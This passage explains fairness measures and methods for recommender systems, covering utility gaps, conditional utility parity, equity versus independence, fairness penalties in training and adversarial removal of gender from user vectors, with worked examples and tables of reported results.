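For ranked lists, the usual measure is the utility gap, the difference between two groups' average recommendation quality. With NDCG as the measure of quality, the gap between the set of men $M$ and the set of women $W$ is

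$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{u \in M} \text{NDCG}_u - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{u \in W} \text{NDCG}_u .$$

A positive gap here means that men get better lists. Some researchers report only the size of the gap, not its direction. Names for the gap also vary. Boratto and colleagues call it demographic parity, a term that many other researchers use for equal rates of positive decisions.

Boratto and colleagues measured the utility gap and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for several recommenders on MovieLens 1M. The table shows the results by gender for six of them, before any attempt to make them fairer.

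| Recommender | Overall NDCG | Utility gap (men minus women) | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN (uses similar items) | 0.140 | 0.038 | 0.030 |
| UserKNN (uses similar users) | 0.137 | 0.031 | 0.074 |
| PMF (probabilistic matrix factorisation) | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| NCF (neural collaborative filtering) | 0.120 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| BiasedMF (matrix factorisation with bias terms) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
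| TopPopular (most popular items) | 0.110 | 0.035 | 0.007 |

The recommender that suggests the most popular films scores them in almost the same way for everybody, so it has by far the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. But men's lists are better than women's by 0.035, almost a third of the overall score. Similar scoring doesn't guarantee equally good recommendations for everyone, particularly when most of the people who made the films popular were men.

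Which group a method disadvantages can also depend on whether ratings or rankings are measured. When Boratto and colleagues divided MovieLens users into two age groups, ItemKNN gave the smaller group worse ranked lists, by 0.027 in NDCG, but more accurate predicted ratings, by 0.039 in RMSE.

The utility gap can be zero even when both women and men get bad recommendations, so researchers need to report each group's score alongside the difference. The gap also doesn't account for films that women would have enjoyed but never rated, because the test counts those as irrelevant.

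Equal opportunity is a different standard, borrowed from classification. It requires people who deserve a positive decision to have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In recommendation, the natural equivalent is that a relevant item should be equally likely to appear in a woman's list and in a man's:

$$\Pr(\text{recommended} \mid \text{relevant, woman}) = \Pr(\text{recommended} \mid \text{relevant, man}) .$$

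Researchers can measure this with recall, the share of a user's relevant items that appear in the list. Unlike non-parity, this standard lets women and men get different lists if they like different things.

Vassøy and Langseth warn that such definitions don't fit recommendation well, because lists have a fixed length and users differ in how many relevant items they have. With a list of ten films, a user with ten relevant films can reach a recall of 100%, but a user with 40 can't get above 25%. If men have more relevant films on record than women, even perfect lists would give women higher recall. NDCG largely avoids this problem because it compares each list with the best possible list for that user.

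Equalised odds adds a second requirement, that irrelevant items be equally likely to be recommended to both groups. This makes sense for loans, because an applicant benefits from approval even when the bank made a mistake. An unwanted film seldom benefits anyone, but Vassøy and Langseth note that the second requirement can also be useful where wrong recommendations do harm, because it spreads the harm evenly between the groups.

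### Gaps that an overall score hides

A utility gap can also be zero because two gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Utility here is a measure of list quality, like NDCG. Suppose a job site's recommendations give women and men the following average utility from three kinds of job.

| | Managerial | Administrative | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Men | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

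Men and women get the same total utility, so the utility gap is zero. But men get three times as much utility from managerial jobs as women do, and women get three times as much from administrative jobs as men do.

*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) distinguishes utility parity, which requires equal total utility, from conditional utility parity, which requires equal utility within every category. Conditional utility parity guarantees utility parity because the utilities in each category add up to the total.

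Taturyan and colleagues tested the distinction on a simulated job platform with 8,000 users and 300 managerial, administrative and other offers. Women and men had the same true interests, but in the training data, a woman's interest in a managerial offer or a man's interest in an administrative one had some chance of going unrecorded. They trained ranking models on these flawed records and scored the results against users' true interests. As they raised the chance of a missing record, women got worse recommendations for managerial jobs, and men for administrative ones. The overall gap stayed close to zero throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

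With the rankers available in the simulation, removing the gaps in every category meant moving towards random rankings, which lowered utility for both women and men. Taturyan and colleagues therefore let the operator set a target level of utility for each category, so that the system can't reach equality just by making a category worse for everyone.

Taturyan and colleagues' comparison on MovieLens shows why the target matters. It tested their method and two others that take categories into account on six film genres. CatFAIR, which Kheya and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the share of women's and men's lists that each category takes up, whether or not the users want those items. It closed the gaps in romance and children's films by making women's recommendations worse, halving their utility from romances. ITFR, a 2024 method that compares recall for every combination of user group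 and item category, raised the utility of horror by 51% but widened the gap between women and men in that genre. Taturyan and colleagues' method, with the target set at 90% of the original utility, narrowed the gap in all six genres and changed each genre's utility by less than 10%.

A perfect recommender can fail conditional utility parity when the groups' tastes differ. If women like more romances than men do, it will give women more of their total utility from romances and so fail the test. The simulation avoids this problem because both groups have the same interests, but men and women in MovieLens may not. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that a gap within a category may partly reflect how often each group is interested in it. They describe a variant closer to equal opportunity that includes only users who are interested in the category and compares their lists with the best possible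 ones. But the category values then no longer add up to the total, so equality in each category doesn't guarantee equality overall.

The choice of categories also matters, because a single "managerial" category could hide a gap between personnel managers and engineering managers, just as the total hid the managerial gap.

### Equity or independence

The rearranged formula for value unfairness shows how equity and independence differ. Equity requires the predicted gap between women and men on each item to match the actual gap, while independence, if applied item by item, requires the predicted gap to be zero. A system can do both only if women and men like the item equally on average. For the course that women rated 4.5 and men rated 3.5, predicting 4.0 for both groups gave a non-parity of zero but a value unfairness of 1, the full gap between their actual ratings.

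The right aim therefore depends heavily on why recorded tastes differ. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) separates the "construct space", which contains the qualities a decision-maker wants to know about, from the "observed space", which contains the data. Nobody can see the construct space, so every claim that a system is fair rests on some assumption about it. The assumption known as "what you see is what you get" is that the two spaces are essentially the same.

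A rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups don't differ in the construct space. Any difference in the data must then come from discrimination or faulty measurement. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) uses school grades to explain the difference between the observed space and the construct space. The observed space holds the grades students received, and the construct space holds the grades they would have received without discrimination.

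*Fairness in Ranking* groups Kamishima and colleagues' independence criterion under the "we're all equal" assumption, although Kamishima and colleagues did not state that assumption. Measures that include utility generally fit "what you see is what you get". Yao and Huang's objection to equal averages also fits that view, because it treats group differences in recorded preferences as real.

Neither view fully fits preferences, though. A woman whose teachers steered her away from programming at school may sincerely dislike it at 20. Her low rating is accurate, but it may also result from discrimination. A system that correctly predicts the rating satisfies equity, and we can't determine whether it should do more for her by collecting more ratings.

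Independence can also be justified without assuming that the groups are equal. In *Model-Based Approaches for Independence-Enhanced Recommendation*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2016) give complying with laws and excluding unwanted information as other reasons for it. A user might not want her gender to influence her recommendations even if it helps predict what she likes.

#### Courses

Polyzou, Kalantzi and Karypis (2021) make a good case for something close to independence in *FaiREO*, a proposal for recommending university courses. They argue that enrolment data carry historical stereotypes, so a system trained on them would rarely recommend coding classes to women, even in a computer science department. A recommendation lets a student consider a course she might otherwise have overlooked. By default, they want each group's share of every course's recommendations to match its share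 of the student body. If 30% of students are women, about 30% of the students who get a recommendation for a given programming course should be women.

Polyzou and colleagues call this equality of opportunity, but the rule doesn't depend on which students would do well in the course or enjoy it, so it is quite different from equal opportunity in the usual sense. They also require each group's recommendations to stay about as good as before. In tests on real and synthetic data, they could greatly improve the distribution of courses, but with some loss in recommendation quality.

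The best reply from the equity side is that recommending a programming course to meet a quota can displace a course the student would have liked more. If the concern is that the system underestimates talented women, underestimation unfairness measures that directly, without requiring the system to recommend programming to women who would hate it.

But this reply works only if the data show which women are talented. Underestimation unfairness compares predictions with the ratings women gave, and women who never took programming gave none. Their preferences are known only in a simulation. Yao and Huang also point out that a student's rating depends partly on whether the class was welcoming. If women give a class low ratings for that reason, the department needs to fix the class whichever criterion the system satisfies. A system that satisfies equity will steer other women away from it, while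 one that satisfies independence will send more of them into an unwelcoming class.

On balance, a moderate form of independence seems reasonable for course recommendations, because reading a course description takes a few minutes and could change a student's career. Polyzou and colleagues also let a department choose different target shares for different courses, so it can avoid strict proportions where they would be unrealistic. The argument would be much weaker if the system assigned courses instead of suggesting them.

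#### Jobs

In job recommendation, many people object to the process as well as the result. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes process fairness, which includes whether a job recommender uses race, from outcome fairness, which concerns whether equally able people get equal results. Kamishima and colleagues appeal to the process when they argue that gender and race should not influence which applicants a system matches with an employer. The Dutch opinion on Facebook's job adverts also counts in favour of independence.

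Independence does not guarantee a gender-blind process, however. The model that *Fairness in Ranking* attributes to Kamishima and colleagues has separate parameters for each group, so it uses people's gender to make the groups' predictions similar. Anyone who thinks gender should play no part in the calculation would still have grounds to object.

People may also prefer recommendations that follow gender patterns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this for college majors in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*. They trained two systems to predict the declared fields of study of 16,619 Facebook users from their likes. One system based its recommendations on the choices of people of the same gender, and the other removed gender information from the user vectors. The second system was fairer in offline tests and no less accurate. But in an online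 study of more than 200 college students, participants preferred the first system on average.

Supporters of equity can say that the students knew what they wanted. Supporters of independence can point to the same study's finding that the gender imbalance students perceived in a career was significantly correlated with whether they accepted the recommendation. They can argue that the students' preferences are therefore part of the problem, which is roughly what the researchers concluded. The study compared the debiased system with one that deliberately used gender, so it doesn't show that students would prefer an ordinary recommender. A student who likes a suggestion when it is made also may not be better off for following it.

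Equal opportunity looks like an attractive compromise because women and men who want a managerial job and could do it would have the same chance of seeing the advert, but those people are hard to identify. A platform will probably infer interest from past clicks and applications, and if it has failed to detect women's interest in managerial jobs, as in Taturyan and colleagues' simulation, the test will exclude the same women. An irrelevant advert wastes only a second or two, while missing a relevant one can mean losing the chance of a job. The case for independence in who sees adverts is therefore stronger for jobs than in most other settings, even if some recommendations become less accurate.

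#### Films

For films, equity is usually the better aim. Women in MovieLens rate musicals higher than men do, and recommending more musicals to people who enjoy them is not obviously unfair. Forcing predicted ratings for men and women to be similar would worsen recommendations for women who love musicals and for men who don't, with little benefit.

The best reply from supporters of independence is that group tastes are a poor guide to individuals. A woman who loves science fiction shouldn't get romances because other women like them. This is a fair complaint about inaccurate predictions, but a better recommender would give her science fiction without making women's and men's lists the same on average. Equity measures can fail to detect this problem, though, because errors in her predictions may cancel out errors in other women's. Checking the size of individual errors within each group, as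 well as the group's average error, would help find people like her.

Kamishima and colleagues' point about unwanted information is stronger here. Some viewers would rather have slightly worse suggestions than suggestions that reflect their gender, and a film service could reasonably offer them a setting for that. Their preference is a weak argument for applying independence to everybody else.

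## Adding a fairness penalty to training

The objective in ordinary matrix factorisation adds up prediction errors without regard to which group they fall on. The most direct remedy is to add a term that depends on the groups, so that training minimises

$$J + \beta\,U .$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary objective (prediction error plus regularisation), the fairness penalty $U$ measures unfairness on the training ratings, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much unfairness counts relative to error. Yao and Huang used each of their five measures as the penalty in turn, always with $\beta = 1$.

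### One training step

The value penalty depends on the gap $d_j = w_j - m_j$ between women's and men's average errors on item $j$. At each step, training moves every prediction in the direction that shrinks the objective. If $W_j$ women have rated the item, one woman's prediction makes up $1/W_j$ of the women's average, and the same goes for the $M_j$ men who rated it. Writing $h(d_j)$ for the item's penalty and $h'(d_j)$ for its slope, the penalty pushes the predictions by amounts proportional to

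$$-\frac{\beta}{n}\cdot\frac{h'(d_j)}{W_j} \ \text{ for each woman}, \qquad +\frac{\beta}{n}\cdot\frac{h'(d_j)}{M_j} \ \text{ for each man}.$$

Suppose 4 women and 20 men have rated a course. The system's predictions are on average 0.5 too low for the women and 0.3 too high for the men, so the gap is −0.8. The slope at that gap is −1.6, as explained below. Without the common factor $\beta/n$, the pushes are as follows.

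| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 4 | 20 |
| Average error | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Push on each prediction | +0.4 | −0.08 |
| Sum of the pushes | +1.6 | −1.6 |

The penalty raises predictions for the women and lowers them for the men. The total push is the same size for both groups, but each woman's prediction gets five times as much as each man's. If only one woman had rated the course, her prediction would get the whole 1.6.

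Yao and Huang's objective divides the error on a single rating by the number of ratings in the whole dataset, but it divides the gap on an item only by the number of items. If items have 100 ratings on average and only one woman has rated a particular item, a gap on that item pushes the prediction for her 100 times as hard as an equally large error in that prediction does. Her rating may be nothing like what other women would give, which is one reason fairness achieved in training can fail to carry over to held-out ratings.

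The push is also the same for every woman who rated the item, so a prediction that was already too high for one woman goes even higher. Because the penalty depends only on the difference between the groups, it can favour worse predictions. If the system overrates a course by 0.2 for women and 0.6 for men, the penalty pushes the men's predictions down but also pushes the women's further up. The error term counteracts this, and $\beta$ determines which term has the larger effect.

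Matrix factorisation can't adjust each prediction separately, so these pushes act on the biases and vectors. The item bias doesn't change, because changing it would shift both groups' predictions equally. The item's vector moves parallel to the line between the average vectors of the women and the men who rated it. In the example, the course becomes a better match for the typical woman among its raters and a worse match for the typical man. This also changes the predictions for students who haven't rated the course, including women with atypical tastes.

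The slope of −1.6 comes from smoothing. The value measure uses the absolute gap $|d_j|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 however small the gap is, so training would tend to overshoot zero and jump back and forth. Yao and Huang replaced $|d_j|$ with $d_j^2$ whenever the gap is smaller than 1. The slope is then $2d_j$, which shrinks to zero as the gap closes. As a side effect, small gaps are barely penalized. A gap of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the item's penalty.

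### Large gains on simulated courses, small ones on films

Yao and Huang first tested the penalties on their simulated courses, with both the population and the observations skewed. They averaged the results over three simulated datasets.

| Penalty used in training | Squared error | Value | Absolute | Under-estimation | Over-estimation | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
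| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
| Non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

The value penalty cut value unfairness by 62%. It also cut the error by more than half, which is surprising because ordinary training only minimises error. This happened partly because the ordinary model was poor. Every true expected rating in the simulation was either 0.6 or −0.6, so predicting 0 for every student and course would have given a squared error of 0.36, only slightly worse than the model's 0.317. The model learned from individual ratings of +1 and −1, which are very noisy. The value penalty compares group averages, in which much of that noise cancels out, so it probably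 gave the model better information about what women and men liked.

The absolute penalty was less effective, even at reducing absolute unfairness. In the example above, the women's average error is 0.5 in size and the men's is 0.3. The absolute penalty would narrow this gap partly by raising the men's predictions, which are already too high.

The parity penalty reduced non-parity but raised value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.697, because women and men in the simulation like different courses.

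Yao and Huang then used MovieLens 1M. They kept the films in five genres and the users who had rated at least 50 of them, which left 2,953 users and 1,006 films. The value penalty lowered value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223, about 5%, and the error hardly changed, from 0.887 to 0.886.

One cause of the difference is the weight. In the simulation, the average gap of 0.65 adds about 0.42 to the smoothed penalty, more than the whole squared error of 0.317. On MovieLens, the average gap of 0.23 adds about 0.05, while the squared error is 0.887. These figures come from test data, and the training figures will have been somewhat different, but $\beta = 1$ clearly meant a heavy penalty on the courses and a light one on the films. Yao and Huang mention that a different weight would be easy to add, but report results only for equal weighting.

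How they scored the predictions also matters. On the courses, they could compare predictions with the students' true expected ratings, but on MovieLens they had only individual held-out ratings. When only a few women in the test data have rated a film, their average error will differ from the men's by chance, and no training penalty can remove that part of the 0.234. Chance affects non-parity much less because it pools all the ratings, and the parity penalty cut non-parity from 0.036 to 0.010.

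MovieLens also can't be used to measure how the penalty affected predictions for films that people never rated. Observation bias causes much of its error on those films, and the simulation did measure the missing ratings. The penalty may have helped more on unrated films than the 5% suggests, or it may have made their predictions worse. The simulation is good evidence that a penalty can correct large, systematic errors, but the only result on real ratings is a very small improvement.

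A penalty also makes training slower. Yao and Huang expected training time to roughly double, but in their implementation, the value penalty increased it from 13 seconds to 44 on the simulated courses.

### Penalties for independence

Kamishima and colleagues wanted independence, so they had no objection to moving predictions away from the ratings. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, a paper that Kamishima co-wrote, give the general objective as

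$$\text{loss}(Y,\hat Y) \;-\; \eta\,\text{indep}(\hat Y,S) \;+\; \lambda\,\text{reg},$$

where $Y$ stands for the actual ratings, $\hat Y$ for the predicted ones and $S$ for the sensitive attribute. The independence term is larger when the predictions are fairer, so the objective subtracts it, and $\eta$ is its weight.

The simplest independence term is mean matching, which is minus the squared difference between the two groups' average predictions:

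$$-\big(\text{mean}(\mathcal D^{(0)}) - \text{mean}(\mathcal D^{(1)})\big)^2 .$$

It gives every prediction for a woman the same push, whatever the item, so a lone rater bears no special burden.

Two later terms also reduce differences in variance. Distribution matching uses the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they overlap less:

$$-\Big(-\ln \int \sqrt{\Pr[\hat Y \mid S=0]\,\Pr[\hat Y \mid S=1]}\;d\hat Y\Big).$$

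The other term uses mutual information, the amount that knowing a person's group reveals about their predicted rating. It is the uncertainty (entropy, written $H$) in all the predictions minus the average uncertainty that remains within each group:

$$-\Big(H(\hat Y) - \sum_s \Pr[S=s]\,H(\hat Y \mid S=s)\Big).$$

Both versions treat the predictions as normally distributed, so the predictions affect them only through their averages and variances. Suppose women and men have equal numbers of predictions, and both groups' predictions average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 0.5 for men. Mean matching gives a penalty of zero, but the other two terms each give 0.11 because a very high or very low prediction is more likely to be for a woman.

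Abdollahpouri and colleagues demonstrate the effect with films released before and after 1990. A standard algorithm predicted higher ratings for the older films, and an independence term brought the two distributions much closer together. This shows that the method works as designed, but the groups were films rather than people.

A penalty for unfairness between user groups may have little effect on what people see. Vassøy and Langseth note that when Kamishima and Akaho applied similar terms to implicit feedback in 2017, the order of each user's ranking changed little. A likely reason is that a system can match the groups' averages by adding the same amount to every score for women. This doesn't change the order of their lists, so women would see the same job suggestions as before.

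Kamishima and colleagues also tried building independence from the sensitive attribute into a probabilistic model of the ratings, instead of using a penalty. The result was less fair than with the penalties. The model ensures independence for ratings drawn at random from its distribution, but a recommender predicts the average of that distribution, which the guarantee does not cover.

Some newer methods apply mutual information to the user vectors themselves. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) adds two weighted terms to a ranking loss. One limits the sensitive information in each vector, and the other preserves the other information in the user's behaviour.

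### Balanced neighbourhoods

Burke, Sonboli and Ordonez-Gauger (2018), in *Balanced Neighborhoods for Multi-sided Fairness in Recommendation*, penalised something that comes before the predictions, namely whose opinions go into them. They modified the Sparse Linear Method (SLIM), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. As *Trust your neighbors* (2021) explains, the standard version predicts a rating from the same user's ratings of other items, and two regularisation terms keep the weights small and most of them at zero. In the version that balances user neighbourhoods, the neighbours are other people:

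$$\hat r_{ui} = \sum_{v \neq u} c_{uv}\, r_{vi},$$

where $c_{uv}$ is the influence of user $v$ on the predictions for user $u$. The added penalty grows with the size of the imbalance

$$B_u = \sum_{v \in W} c_{uv} - \sum_{v \in M} c_{uv},$$

which is zero when women and men have equal total influence on user $u$.

On a job site, a woman's neighbours might be mostly other women, with a total weight of 0.6, while her male neighbours have a total weight of 0.2. If the women have mostly clicked on administrative jobs, she will mostly see administrative jobs. Reducing the imbalance of 0.4 gives more influence to men who share some of her interests, so jobs popular with those men move up her list. The recommendations stay personal because the system still selects which men and women to learn from.

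Burke and colleagues scored fairness by comparing how often each group got recommendations of a desired kind. Boratto and colleagues describe the score for films as a ratio that is 1 when both groups get the same number of films of the desired genre and below 1 when the protected group gets fewer. Burke and colleagues reported fairer outcomes on real datasets with minimal loss in ranking performance.

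DARELab's later project, *Fair Neighbors*, describes the method as slow to compute and says that its rigid balancing often reduces accuracy. This is plausible, since a user's most useful neighbours may not be half women and half men. MovieLens has about two and a half men for every woman, so if a user's neighbours reflected that ratio, balancing the groups would require giving each woman about two and a half times the weight of each man. DARELab has developed two alternative algorithms.

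### Recommending careers and college majors

A fairness penalty can be hard to apply to career recommendations because most people have only one career, so each user provides little data. In *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2020) address this with a three-step method that starts by learning about users from more plentiful data.

1. Train a neural network to predict which films a user has rated, or which Facebook pages a user has liked. This gives each user a vector.
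2. Find the direction that runs from the average man's vector to the average woman's, scale it to length 1 as $v_B$, and remove that component from every user's vector: $p_u' = p_u - (p_u \cdot v_B)\,v_B$.
3. Keep the user vectors fixed and train the network further to predict occupations or college majors, with a fairness penalty.

The second step removes gender differences that come from films or page likes. The penalty in the third step deals with those in the careers themselves. For each career $i$, let $\bar y_M$ and $\bar y_W$ be the average predicted probabilities for men and women. Apart from a small adjustment for sparse data, the unfairness is

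$$\epsilon_i = \max\left( \left|\ln \frac{\bar y_M}{\bar y_W}\right|,\ \left|\ln \frac{1-\bar y_M}{1-\bar y_W}\right| \right).$$

If the averages for computer science are 0.12 for men and 0.10 for women, the first ratio is 1.2 and $\epsilon_i$ is 0.18. The penalty is the average of $\epsilon_i$ over all careers, with a weight of 0.1. Islam and colleagues aimed for an average of zero, which is a form of independence. The formula also allows a target equal to the gap already in the data, which would penalise the system only for widening that gap.

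They tested the method on 4,920 MovieLens users with 17 occupations and on 13,362 Facebook users with 169 majors. The hit rate in the table is the share of test users whose real occupation ranked in the top 5, or whose real major ranked in the top 10 against 100 randomly chosen majors.

| Model | Occupations: hit rate | Occupations: average $\epsilon$ | Majors: hit rate | Majors: average $\epsilon$ |
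|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network, no fairness steps | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.559 | 0.376 |
| Vector correction only | 0.667 | 0.097 | 0.557 | 0.363 |
| Penalty only | 0.665 | 0.120 | 0.556 | 0.314 |
| Full method | 0.670 | 0.083 | 0.551 | 0.302 |
| Matrix factorisation with Yao and Huang's absolute penalty | 0.588 | 0.096 | 0.163 | 0.629 |

The full method cut unfairness by 56% for occupations and 20% for majors, with almost no change in the hit rate. Both steps are useful, since correcting the vectors helped more with occupations and the penalty helped more with majors.

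Islam and colleagues illustrate the effect with users' top recommendations. Women were 27% of the computer science majors in the data but 48% of the users for whom the method ranked computer science first. For homemaker, the share of women fell from 97% to 50%. Computer science still went disproportionately to men and homemaking to women, since women made up 62% of the Facebook users with a major and only 28% of the MovieLens users with an occupation.

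An equal chance of being recommended computer science also does little for women if the system rarely recommends it to anyone. Computer science was among the ten majors that a network without pre-training or fairness steps recommended most often to men. With the full method, it was in the top ten for neither men nor women, and psychology and English literature headed both lists. The two networks differ in more than fairness, so the penalty may not have caused this change.

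The hit rate is also a strange measure of career advice, because it counts a recommendation as correct when it matches the person's current occupation. "Student" was one of the careers that the method recommended most often to MovieLens users. The experiment shows that a system can predict people's occupations about as well with much less gender difference in its scores, but it doesn't show that the recommendations would be good for anyone's career.

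### The choice of weight and the cost in accuracy

Islam and colleagues tried several penalty weights on separate data and chose the one that gave the fairest results and lost no more than 2% of accuracy. This is more sensible than fixing the weight at 1, because an operator can judge whether a 2% loss is acceptable, while a weight means little outside a particular dataset and formula.

An operator can also set a limit on unfairness and have the penalty's weight adjusted automatically to meet it. One version of *FAIDER* (2026), a method for recommenders built on language models, continually adjusts the weight to hold fairness violations at a chosen rate. In the paper's MovieLens tests with fixed weights, heavier penalties reduced both the measured disparity and the quality of the rankings, and quality fell faster at higher weights.

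Changing the penalty's weight normally requires retraining the model. Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Post-Training Fairness Control*, avoid this with Cofair, a system designed for groups such as women and men. It trains one shared network with a small add-on network for each of several fairness levels, and the operator picks a level after training. The penalty at each level depends on how easily another network can predict a user's gender from their vector. Cofair adjusts the penalty weights during training, and a further penalty discourages any user's vector from revealing more at a stricter level. Chen and colleagues report that Cofair's trade-offs between fairness and accuracy are as good as or better than those of existing methods.

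Group sizes also affect the balance. Zhang, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, penalise differences in training loss between pairs of users in the same group. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so they divide each group's total by its number of members to stop large groups from dominating. They group users by how much each contributes to training, and they want bigger contributors to get recommendations at least as good as everyone else's. They intend this to complement fairness between demographic groups, but the two could easily conflict on a site like Last.fm, where women and older people tend to listen less.

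How much accuracy a penalty has to cost depends on what it penalises. The value penalty has no basic conflict with accuracy, but the parity penalty does whenever the groups' actual averages differ. If a share $s$ of the ratings come from women and the averages are $g$ apart, closing the gap in predictions that were right on average for each group adds at least

$$s(1-s)\,g^2$$

to the mean squared error. For a course that equal numbers of women and men rated 4.5 and 3.5 on average, that is 0.25. For the gap of 0.036 on MovieLens, it is at most about 0.0003, which helps explain why the parity penalty did not measurably change the error there. Removing sensitive information from the vectors can have a similar cost. *Improving Group Fairness in Tensor Completion via Imbalance Mitigating Entity Augmentation* (2025) warns that it can increase error because sensitive attributes often help to predict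 the missing values.

The effect on ranking quality also varies between datasets. *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) compares two methods of choosing which well-served users a fairness term should match with poorly served ones. On two datasets, the more elaborate method improved overall NDCG and narrowed the gap between the groups. On MovieLens, it narrowed the gap from 0.039 to 0.016 but lowered NDCG from 0.588 to 0.574.

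A limit on the overall loss of accuracy, such as Islam and colleagues' 2%, doesn't determine how that loss is split between groups. If 72% of users are men and both groups start with equally good recommendations, a 2% overall loss could mean that men lose about 3% and women nothing, or that women lose about 7% and men nothing. An operator who accepts such a loss for fairness should therefore check each group's accuracy before and after adding the penalty.

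## Removing the sensitive attribute from user representations

Most fairness penalties act on a system's predictions, but researchers have also tried changing the user vectors that produce those predictions. In matrix factorisation, one short vector holds what the system has learned about a user's tastes. If nobody could tell the user's gender from this vector, gender could not shape the recommendations through it.

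Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, write this aim as

$$I(p_u;\,a_u) = 0 ,$$

where $p_u$ is the user's vector, $a_u$ is the sensitive attribute and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other. This single condition covers the whole catalogue, because the predictions for any given film then have the same distribution for women and men. It is therefore a strong form of independence. In models with a user bias $b_u$, that number would have to meet the condition too.

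User vectors can reveal sensitive attributes that the recommender was never given. Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, trained a ranking model on MovieLens 1M without using gender or age. A classifier could then predict a user's gender from a 50-number vector with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for always guessing "man". For seven age groups, accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the largest group.

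Later studies mostly report AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC is the better measure here because women are a minority in MovieLens. A classifier might give most women a somewhat higher probability of being female than most men, but give nobody a probability above 50%. It would then label everyone male, and its accuracy would be 71.7%, the share of men in the dataset, even though its AUC would be well above 0.5.

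### Training against an adversary

Islam and colleagues' vector correction removed one direction, the line from the average man's vector to the average woman's. A classifier could still find gender in other patterns, such as women's vectors being more spread out. Adversarial training, which Resheff and colleagues brought to recommenders, targets any pattern that a classifier can learn. It trains the recommender alongside an adversary, a classifier $h_\omega$ that tries to predict the attribute from the vector:

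$$\min_{\Theta}\,\max_{\omega}\;\Big[\,L_{\text{rec}}(\Theta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_u L_{\text{adv}}\big(h_\omega(p_u),\,a_u\big)\Big].$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommender's ordinary loss, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's prediction error. Training adjusts the adversary's parameters $\omega$ to reduce $L_{\text{adv}}$, and adjusts the recommender's parameters $\Theta$, which include the user vectors, to reduce $L_{\text{rec}}$ while increasing $L_{\text{adv}}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much increasing $L_{\text{adv}}$ counts in the recommender's training.

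A gradient reversal layer between the user vector and the adversary lets ordinary training software do both jobs at once. One training step goes as follows.

1. The vector passes through the layer unchanged, and the adversary predicts the user's gender.
2. The software works out how each number in the adversary and in the vector should change to reduce the adversary's error.
3. The adversary's numbers change in that direction, so it gets better at predicting gender.
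4. On the way back to the vector, the layer flips the sign of the change and multiplies it by $\lambda$, so the vector moves in the direction that makes gender harder to predict.
5. The vector also moves in the direction that improves the recommendations.

With a learning rate of $\alpha$, the rule for the vector is

$$p_u \leftarrow p_u - \alpha\left[\frac{\partial L_{\text{rec}}}{\partial p_u} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial p_u}\right].$$

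Suppose a man's vector is (1.0, −0.5), and the adversary computes the probability that he is a man by taking the dot product of the vector with the weights (2, 0) and applying a sigmoid, which gives 0.88. The gradient of the adversary's error with respect to his vector is (−0.24, 0). With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the reversed step changes his vector to (0.976, −0.5), which slightly lowers the probability the same adversary would compute. The adversary's own weights move to (2.012, −0.006), so it starts to use the second number as well. If the first number helps to predict which films he likes, the recommendation term pushes that number back up.

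Bose and Hamilton show that the vectors would lose all information about the attribute if the adversary were powerful enough and always trained to its optimum, and if $\lambda$ grew without limit. But giving every user the same vector would also remove this information, and would make the recommendations useless. With a realistic $\lambda$, some information can remain.

Training can also go wrong with some settings. With ten-number vectors and $\lambda = 0.1$, Resheff and colleagues reduced the accuracy of predicting gender and age to that of guessing the largest group. The share of users whose last film appeared in their top ten fell only from 3.05% to 2.88%. But with 50-number vectors and $\lambda = 1$, gender accuracy rose to 86%, compared with 77.8% for the ordinary model. They suspected that the learning rate was too high and training had diverged.

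The gradient from an adversary that has not yet learned to predict the sensitive attribute is also useless for training the recommender. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in recommenders that train on users' own devices by applying the reversed gradient to a user's vector only when the adversary has predicted that user's attribute correctly.

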